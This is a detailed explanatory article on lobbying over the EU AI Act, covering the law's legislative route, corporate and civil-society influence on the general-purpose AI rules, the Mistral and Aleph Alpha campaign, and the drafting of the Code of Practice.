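# Lobbying in Brussels over the EU AI Act

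## How the EU makes and enforces AI rules, and how the lobbying began

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024, applies in stages, and covers companies that sell AI in the EU's 27 member states, wherever they are based. The EU institutions draft, amend and enforce the law in Brussels, so companies, governments, rights groups, trade unions, creators and AI safety organisations lobby there. They use meetings, position papers, suggested amendments, open letters and paid-for research. This lobbying began in 2018, three years before a draft law existed, and continued after adoption because the Act leaves much of its practical detail to later documents.

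The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, took effect only in December 2026. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or guides a surgical robot, may be sold, but the provider (the company that develops the system) must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) has some duties too. These rules do not apply yet, because the AI Omnibus, an amending law of mid-2026, postponed them to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Under the Act's transparency rules,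 users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, the adaptable kind behind ChatGPT. All their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also address "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Most AI falls into none of these categories and carries few or no duties.

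### The route of an EU law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. Officials usually publish a policy paper first, hold a public consultation and write an impact assessment. A few dozen people control the text at this stage, so lobbyists can shape it by persuading them, without having to win a vote. Outsiders can read the consultation responses and, once the proposal is published, the impact assessment. They see drafts only if someone leaks them.

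The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and each can rewrite any article. In Parliament, the member who leads work on the law, called the rapporteur, drafts a report. Other members propose amendments, and committees vote before the full chamber does. Parliament publishes the amendments, so anyone can compare their wording with a trade association's position paper. Political groups mostly bargain in private over which amendments to keep.

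The Council represents national governments. Civil servants from the 27 capitals go through the text article by article, ambassadors settle any remaining disputes, and the country holding the six-month presidency writes the compromise drafts. A text needs the support of 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can therefore block it, so lobbyists have much to gain from winning over a few large governments. The Council keeps most of its working drafts confidential, and governments circulate unofficial position documents, called "non-papers", which reach the public mainly through leaks.

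Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet in a trilogue, where the Commission acts as broker and defends its own proposal. They work from a table with four columns, three for the institutions' versions and one for the compromise. The meetings are closed, and anything in dispute can change in them, sometimes overnight. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that Parliament cannot have a general policy of refusing to release these tables, but a request can take weeks, by which time the compromise may be final. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that this secrecy favours well-connected and well-funded lobbyists. That seems right, because nobody can object to wording they have not seen, and seeing it in time depends on contacts.

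Parliament and the Council then vote in public on the agreed text and almost always accept it unchanged. Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, and the Council approved it in May.

Much remains undecided even then. The Commission writes guidelines on how it reads the law, and usually consults on them. Technical standards matter at least as much. The private European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Shaping a draft takes the time and money to send experts to the committees, so in practice it is mostly companies that do it. The public sees little before a late consultation through national standards bodies. *Innovation or irrelevance*, an account of technology lobbying published by the Dutch research and campaign group SOMO, objects that industry-dominated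 bodies are settling questions of fundamental rights behind closed doors. This criticism overlooks the Commission's check on the process, since a standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it.

### The first round, 2018–2021

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and advise on policy. SOMO counted 56 experts, 37 of whom represented the technology industry, including Google and IBM, though who counts as "industry" is partly a matter of judgement. It also found that nine of the academics and civil society members had funding ties to large technology companies. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, gave its size as 52 and counted four ethicists, a small minority of either total.

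Metzinger described what happened next in an April 2019 piece in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, had to draw up "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, the group's chair, the former Nokia president Pekka Ala-Pietilä, first asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether. Metzinger called the result "ethics washing".

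This is one angry participant's version, though the published guidelines do use the term "critical concerns" where he had wanted "red lines". It is unclear how much the defeat mattered, since the guidelines were not binding. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the Commission's 2021 proposal included a ban on social scoring by public authorities. The Act does not ban autonomous weapons because it does not cover military uses.

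In February 2020, the Commission set out its plans for binding rules in a white paper, a policy document that precedes a proposal. It suggested mandatory requirements for high-risk AI only, covering areas such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A draft leaked in January had suggested a three-to-five-year ban on facial recognition in public places, but the final version only called for a debate on the subject.

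The consultation on the white paper drew 1,216 responses, and they are the best evidence of what the different camps wanted before the lobbying hardened. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, removed the anonymous responses, private citizens and organisations from outside the EU, which left 505, of which 201 came from businesses and their associations. They then built two scores from 1 to 5. The first averages six answers on how important various worries about AI are, such as danger to safety, discrimination and decisions nobody can explain. The second averages six answers on how important it is that the law contain particular mandatory requirements. Their model gives these averages:

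| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other groups and wanted laxer rules, and these differences are statistically significant. Their score of 4.18 was still above "important", however. Technology companies appeared less worried than other firms by 0.4 points, though the evidence for this is weak, and their support for requirements did not differ measurably. Businesses' predicted support for strict requirements also falls as a country's AI industry gets stronger, from 4.4 at the bottom of a 0-to-10 index of commercial AI development to 4.1 at the top. The gap between business and other groups widens as well.

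So in 2020 hardly anyone in this sample opposed regulation altogether. But the respondents were self-selected, as Tallberg and colleagues acknowledge, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Agreeing that human oversight is important also commits a company to little. Who checks compliance has larger consequences, but the six items do not cover it. The written comments come closer to addressing this. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, wanted the law to "avoid burdensome requirements", while PICUM, an NGO that defends undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to evaluate compliance in place of self-regulation.

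Business largely got what it wanted on who would assess high-risk AI systems. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that large technology companies lobbied the Commission during the drafting to let providers assess their own. The proposal that Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton presented in April 2021 let most providers of standalone high-risk systems do so, with remote biometric identification as the main exception. The Commission's stated reason was that outside auditors had long experience with product safety but very little with this kind of AI. That reason and the lobbying may both have shaped the decision.

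SOMO goes further and attributes the proposal's whole design, which treats AI as a product to certify, to the industry majority in the expert group. This is harder to accept because the EU had regulated toys, machinery and medical devices in roughly this way for decades, and officials following that approach would have produced much the same structure without lobbying.

### The AI Office and the bodies around it

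The Commission enforces part of the Act through its AI Office, which it created, according to the OECD, by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the Act entered into force. The Office is not an independent agency but part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the department responsible for digital policy. It answers to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. Its two jobs, enforcing the rules and promoting AI, can conflict. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" do most of the enforcement, while the other four, which cover robotics, innovation, societal good and health, mainly promote the development and use of AI.

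Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, became the AI Office's first head in May 2024 (Kroet, 2024). Kilian Gross took charge of the regulation unit, but the safety unit still had no head that June, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Commission eventually appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the post, according to MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. In 2026 Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became Lead Scientific Adviser.

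Staff numbers depend on who is counting and when:

- Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office's own page had put the total at more than 125 in May 2026.
- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave the lower figure of 36 for the safety unit in July.
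- The New York Times reported about 40 in September, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relates.
- The safety and compliance units together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The 38 extra people that Fortune (2026) mentions are probably the same recruitment round.

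Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of Parliament, has argued that those two units need at least 200 people. Even with the new posts, they would have little more than half that number. A small office depends more on what companies choose to tell it, which gives those companies a form of influence that lobbying statistics don't capture.

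Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum for banned practices is €35 million or 7%. The Office has so far used its powers to put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle nearly all the rest, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone seeking lenient enforcement of the high-risk rules will therefore have to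 lobby in all 27 national capitals as well as in Brussels.

The AI Act has three advisory bodies. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states and coordinates national authorities. The country holding the Council presidency has chaired it until now, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Board adopted a rule for an elected chair with a two-year term. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and it can formally alert the AI Office to a model that it considers a systemic risk. The Advisory Forum gives interest groups seats of their own. In November its members elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for the non-commercial side and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata for the commercial side, according to the European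 Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Unlike the expert group of 2018, the Forum has this balance between commercial and non-commercial interests built in, but it was set up after the main decisions and can only advise.

### What lobbying figures measure

Most numbers about lobbying in Brussels come from the Transparency Register, a public database in which organisations declare their own lobbying budget, staff and the laws they track. The register's secretariat checks only some of the entries. Organisations must register to meet commissioners and senior officials. The Commission publishes those meetings, and members of Parliament have had to publish theirs since 2023. National officials in the Council disclose far less, although their governments vote on every law. Researchers and journalists who want to know what was said in a meeting file requests under the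 EU's access-to-documents rules, and often wait months for minutes and emails with parts blacked out.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl jointly calculated that the whole digital industry was spending €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. In the first half of 2025, the large technology companies averaged more than one meeting per working day with senior Commission staff, most often about AI, and two a day with members of Parliament.

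These totals cover every EU law a company lobbies on, including the competition and platform rules, and nobody outside the companies can say what share went to the AI Act. They also miss a lot of lobbying by the trade associations, think tanks and consultancies that companies pay, because these groups register separately or lobby in national capitals. In September 2021 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that Apple helps to fund, invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with Apple about digital regulation. SOMO found that no notes of the discussion exist.

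Better data would not settle the matter either. A company may spend the most on fights it is about to lose, so a large budget can be a sign of weakness. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms, passed in 2022 despite one of the heaviest lobbying campaigns Brussels had seen, although the companies won concessions. An official who meets Google ten times and then writes what Google wanted may have already agreed with Google.

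A convincing case that lobbying influenced a law needs a dated request, a later change in the text that matches it, and some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. For the self-assessment rule of 2021, there is a dated request, but the evidence of a matching change is loose because the relevant drafts are not public. There is also little reason to think the rule depended on lobbying, since the Commission had a plausible reason of its own for it.

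## The negotiations over general-purpose AI, 2021–2024

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. It set companies' duties according to a system's intended purpose, and a model that can draft job adverts, poems or medical notes has no single purpose. A company that trained such a model had no duties under the draft, but a company that sold it as a tool for sorting job applications became the provider of a high-risk system. Governments and members of Parliament spent the next 32 months rewriting this part of the proposal, and in November 2023 it nearly prevented the law from passing.

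### From no rule to Article 28b

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, drafted the first provision. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm that traced the successive versions, this draft excluded general-purpose AI as such from the Act and covered only its sale or use for a purpose that the Act already regulated. France, which took over in January 2022, reversed this by proposing that general-purpose systems meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use them in high-risk ways. The Czech presidency lengthened the list of requirements, and the Council adopted the result in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. But the text left the Commission to decide later how the requirements applied, and a provider could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November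 2023, links the postponement to intense lobbying by large technology companies.

OpenAI was already lobbying by June 2022, when its staff first met Commission officials. In September it sent the Commission and Council a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, obtained through a freedom of information request. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself". It also asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have classed any system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work.

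In March 2023 Parliament's two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that produce complex text without human oversight, including ChatGPT, as high-risk. This was close to what OpenAI feared. Axel Voss objected that it would cover many activities that "are not risky at all". Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month in the year's data. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of them, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

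Parliament dropped the idea and instead included Article 28b, a separate set of duties for "foundation models", in the position it adopted in June 2023. All providers of these models would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI and summarise their use of copyrighted training data.

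Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." OpenAI's request is dated, and the change matches it. OpenAI also said it supported the new category. But conservative members had their own objections to the high-risk label, so it might have been dropped even without OpenAI's request. Article 28b also still put binding duties on OpenAI that were not in the 2021 proposal.

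### What the American companies wanted

Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Most duties would then fall on the deployer, or on the smaller firm that turned a model into a product. One reasonable argument for this is that a hospital knows how it uses a chatbot, while the model's developer does not. But the hospital cannot inspect the training data or repair the model, and some harms, such as collecting personal data for training, happen before deployment. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made that last point in a 2023 report that more than 50 experts and institutions signed.

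After June the companies' requests became more detailed. Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show that Google asked in early September for rules covering only the most capable models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that are not on the market. Both wanted to limit the duty to tell people about AI to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes, which would have left out text chatbots. Google, Microsoft and Meta also opposed disclosing copyrighted training material and reporting environmental impact.

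Meta sent governments a 134-page table that copied the negotiators' four-column format. It put "Meta's suggestion" in the column for the compromise, with reasons for rewording dozens of articles. Such a table is useful to an overworked official because the text is ready to paste, and few NGOs could afford to produce one.

Senior executives lobbied in person. Sam Altman of OpenAI toured European capitals in May 2023 and said the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat. Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day and, with Thierry Breton, announced a voluntary "AI Pact" to cover the years before the Act applied. Microsoft's president visited the Commission a month later.

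In October the negotiators moved towards sorting models into tiers, with the strictest duties, including regular external vetting, for a top class of "very capable" models. Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only that class, while Google wanted negotiators to reject the tiered approach, comparing it to regulating how a factory builds a car when a crash test would be enough. Microsoft's paper is dated 13 October, four days before the plan became public, and Corporate Europe Observatory takes the date as proof that the company had inside knowledge. That is plausible, but Parliament's June position already treated models in tiers, so a well-informed lobbyist could have guessed the direction.

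The same investigation produced the best-known figures on access. Members of Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to 12 October, when the data were collected. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, or two thirds, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Senior Commission officials and commissioners held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

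In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share of Commission meetings at 78%, down from 87% in its first count. The only apparent reason for the difference is that the new figure covers all of 2023, while the first could not have included the last weeks of the year. The group published no counts or method with the 78%. Lowering the share that far would take about 30 more meetings, half of them with industry. A Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) press release misstated the statistic as 78% of senior officials meeting industry.

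Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, wants the EU to keep large technology companies away from lawmakers, as it does with tobacco companies. The group's counts come from official disclosures, so there is little reason to doubt the imbalance they show. However, more companies than charities will lobby on a law about companies' products, even when officials are impartial.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

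By early November the tiered plan looked close to agreement. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November that required documentation from all foundation model providers. It also required audits and systemic risk assessments from the most powerful. Four days later, at a technical working party meeting, French, German and Italian officials opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives left two hours early. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the law.

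On 18 November the governments of Italy, France and Germany proposed an alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in the non-paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Each developer would have to publish a "model card" describing the model's capabilities, limits and test results. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. Sanctions might follow after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the codes and an impact assessment supported sanctions. The governments also rejected the two tiers. "This is a declaration of war," a Parliament official told Euractiv (2023).

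Two start-ups had pressed for this position. One was Mistral AI, founded in Paris in April 2023. Cédric O, a co-founding shareholder, was its public affairs adviser. He had advised President Macron and then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after its founding, when it had about 20 employees. Vranken reports in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that the company opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer with O in charge. In June O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that Parliament's text would impose disproportionate costs on companies. From September O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the French government's committee on generative AI, alongside Google and Meta. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that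 France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former colleagues in government, and that French senators criticised the conflict of interest.

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, met German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's August retreat at Meseberg. The company's August entry in the German lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023) names the AI Act and lists the Chancellery and ministries among its contacts. In October, Andrulis said on a panel with Habeck that "foundational technology" needed no regulation at all, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*.

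They argued that Google could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but a company of 20 people could not, so strict rules would protect the American firms they were meant to restrain. O said the Act could "kill" Mistral. However, the tiered plan put its heaviest duties on the largest models, nearly all of them American. According to The Decoder, the governments responded that binding only the big providers might make customers trust smaller European ones less. Mistral also hoped to build models large enough for the top tier.

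Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, argued that the non-paper would shift the costs to thousands of small firms and public bodies that adapt the models and have less power to fix the models' flaws. Other critics doubted that Mistral was an independent European challenger. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* established that the two companies were negotiating while Mistral lobbied. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The overlap doesn't show that it was, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

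Later events count against the forecast. By 2026 Mistral had 1,000 staff and a €12 billion valuation, and Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that its compliance team had five people, which was manageable (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Mensch still worried about founders starting out now. Aleph Alpha had given up on frontier models by July 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, 2025), before the Act's duties for such models applied.

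The start-ups probably did more to give willing ministers an argument and a deadline than to change their minds. The evidence that they moved a government is stronger for France, whose own presidency had proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, before Mistral existed. O told the same inquiry under oath that his views had not changed "d'un iota" (one bit) and that the provisions he opposed dated from September 2023 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026), a date that is hard to reconcile with the June 2023 letter. But ChatGPT had also changed the economics between 2022 and 2023, and the French and German governments both wanted national champions. Macron announced €500 million for them in June 2023, and an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry that April recommended that the ministry make itself "visible" on AI.

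### Did the companies capture the law?

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers, replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and proposed computing power as the first measure of systemic risk. TIME reported that the top tier would face only an additional non-binding code. At a meeting on 27 November, Parliament's negotiators accepted a code of conduct but wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models with systemic risk, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Spanish presidency said it would not go beyond codes.

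The deal reached on 8 December 2023, after some 36 hours of talks, places binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Corporate Europe Observatory said only GPT-4 met that threshold at the time, but many models have passed it since. Providers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are close to what Parliament demanded on 27 November.

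| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Binding for all foundation models | A model card for each model | Binding for all, lighter for most open-source models |
| Risk assessment and testing | Binding for all, with independent experts | Test results in the model card | Binding above the threshold, internal testing allowed |
| Stricter tier for the largest models | No, but extra duties for generative models | Opposed | Yes |
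| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies had "successfully captured" the policy process. The companies did win a great deal compared with Parliament's June text. The final Act does not require providers of most models to assess risks to fundamental rights. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis praised improvements "on the finish line". The companies' clearest success was on independent experts. Microsoft asked in September for their removal from the text, and although the October plan still included external vetting, the final Act does not require it. The US government had asked for something similar, so it is hard to say how much credit each deserves.

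"Captured" overstates the lobbyists' influence on the Act. The three governments opposed a second tier and initial sanctions, but the law includes both a second tier and fines. The American companies wanted duties to fall on deployers, but the Act also places them on model providers. OpenAI now publishes summaries of its training data, citing its obligations under the Act. Chatbots must be identified as such, which Google and Microsoft opposed. Every developer of a large model ended up worse off than under the Commission's original proposal. The timing of the fines does resemble the non-paper's approach, because the duties applied from August 2025 but fines only a year later, which in practice gave companies an observation period. No public evidence links this delay to the three governments, and the new AI Office needed time to hire staff anyway.

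Outsiders can only guess why the governments gave way, because the decisive bargaining was held in private. Time was short because European elections were due in June 2024, and nobody wanted to be blamed for losing the whole Act. Germany's approval was still in doubt in late January. By then even the KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI industry association to which Aleph Alpha belonged, was asking whether the Act's failure would do more harm than the Act itself. All 27 governments approved the Act on 2 February.

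### Rights groups and safety organisations

EDRi, Access Now and their allies cared most about the people AI is used on. They campaigned for a complete ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places. The 2021 proposal banned live use by police, with exceptions. Parliament's June 2023 text removed the exceptions, but the December deal restored them in narrower form. Police may scan crowds live to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes, normally with advance approval from a court or independent authority. The deal classed searches of recorded footage as high-risk but did not generally ban them. The main opponents of a complete ban were governments defending their police, so the number of corporate lobbying meetings explains little of this defeat.

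The groups secured bans on untargeted scraping of facial images and on emotion recognition at work and in schools, neither of which the Commission had proposed. Public bodies and some private ones, such as banks assessing credit, must also examine the effects on fundamental rights before using many high-risk systems.

Companies mattered more in the dispute over the "filter", which would exempt some systems from the high-risk category. Under the 2021 proposal, any system used in a listed area, such as hiring, was automatically high-risk. Uber complained that this covered all AI used in employment. In its 2022 paper, OpenAI said that using AI to draft a job description, for example, or exam questions that a teacher would then check, should not count as high-risk. Parliament's text let providers notify authorities that their system posed no significant risk, and during the trilogues the Commission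 proposed conditions for exemption that providers would assess for themselves.

More than a hundred civil society organisations called the filter a "dangerous loophole", because the company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. Parliament's own legal service also criticised it for leaving producers too much discretion. Negotiators still agreed on the filter in principle in late October. The final version exempts systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare an assessment. Daniel Leufer of Access Now had told Perrigo that an earlier version "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The rights groups failed to stop the exemption but gained two limits on it. Systems that profile people are always high-risk in the listed areas, and a provider that exempts its own system must document its reasoning and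 register the system. Microsoft had wanted to keep such assessments internal unless an authority asked for them.

AI safety organisations had the narrower aim of getting general-purpose AI into the law. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had asked for this since 2021. The Future Society, a think tank with an office in Brussels, argued for duties that grow with a model's capability, and estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top class of the October plan. KIRA, a small German group, declares in the Bundestag's lobbying register that it also lobbied to extend the Act to general-purpose AI (*Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens AI Act*, 2024). In the last weeks of the negotiations, researchers including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke out against weakening the rules.

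O credits the safety camp with more influence than it usually claims for itself. In the 2026 Assemblée nationale hearing, O said the Commission "woke up" to large models after Elon Musk's letter on AI risks, apparently the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. But the Council had adopted rules for general-purpose AI three months before the letter, which may have contributed instead to the later focus on systemic risk. O also said that training above the computing threshold requires authorisation, but the provider only has to notify the Commission.

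Rights groups also wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI, but they disliked how it was included. Chander had already complained that Parliament's June text covered such systems only "to a limited extent", and the deal narrowed the risk duties to the few largest models. Organisations worried mainly about catastrophe could accept that narrowing. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk suited the technology companies, because it won them political access and drew attention away from discrimination and other present harms. But such talk also helped justify the only tier in which developers must test for danger, which Google had tried to stop. The safety organisations' main loss was their failure to secure compulsory outside auditing. The Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, but leaves most of the detail on how to do so to a code of practice.

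## The Code of Practice: AI companies, creators and safety groups

The Act does not specify which systemic risks developers of the largest models must look for, what counts as an adequate test or how much risk is acceptable. Testing methods change within months and technical standards take years, so lawmakers left these questions to a Code of Practice that would serve until standards were ready. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties it explains are binding either way. Signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods work equally well. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) predicts that this will take extensive effort.

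Work on the Code began in September 2024 under 13 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed to chair and vice-chair four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical measures to reduce it, and company governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Daniel Privitera, the founder of KIRA, was one of his vice-chairs. Both had pressed for safety rules in 2023 and were now helping to write them. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The experts missed their deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025.

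### Access to the drafters

About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, and only a small minority were companies that build the models. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that model developers instead had too much influence. The chairs held separate workshops for model providers. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list.

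The other 350 or so organisations had working group meetings and crowded plenaries, in which they could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They sent in questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants said they never received the minutes of the provider workshops that the organisers had promised. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, which represents authors' associations, asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the March draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, the organisers were saying only minor changes were still possible.

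A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity and channels, according to Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The separate workshops make that hard to accept. Google was right about the numbers, but the chairs did not decide by vote, so discussing the wording with them mattered more than having a large delegation. The workshops did have a legitimate purpose, since only the providers know in detail how they test their models. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI safety, called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

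Access became more unequal towards the end. In June 2025 Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society wrote that the Commission was meeting a few leading American companies one by one and showing the latest text only to them. The Future Society wanted a strict Code.

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, had all the large technology companies as paying members. The contractors prepared meetings and summarised comments for the drafters, which gave them some opportunity to favour clients. Nobody has shown that they did so, and a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

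### What changed between the drafts

The December draft required every signatory with a model above the Act's threshold to assess systemic risks. A second, much weaker category covered additional risks to consider. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was on the mandatory list. Google and Microsoft each asked national governments to make it optional, in confidential papers that used identical words. The March draft listed it as optional.

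This is better evidence of influence than exists for most of the AI Act, because the request was specific and the chairs granted it in the next draft. The shared wording suggests that the two competitors coordinated, or that both copied from a common source such as a trade association. The chairs may have made the change anyway. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and small models also produce discriminatory output, so a careful reader could have reached the companies' position from the definition alone.

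The politicians who had negotiated the Act rejected that reading. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues wrote in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (March 2025) that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They argued that capability helps determine which models fall under the systemic risk rules, but that providers of those models must assess all the serious harms they might cause, and that the drafters had confused the two questions. They pointed to a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that mentions "harmful bias and discrimination". They also argued that a code cannot narrow what legislators have agreed, and asked Virkkunen to reject any version that did.

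Seven of the letter's eight signatories were current or former members of Parliament, and the eighth, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the Spanish Council presidency. They ranged from Greens to conservatives and included Axel Voss, who had opposed classifying ChatGPT as high-risk in 2023. This suggests that the letter's support extended beyond people who always want stricter rules.

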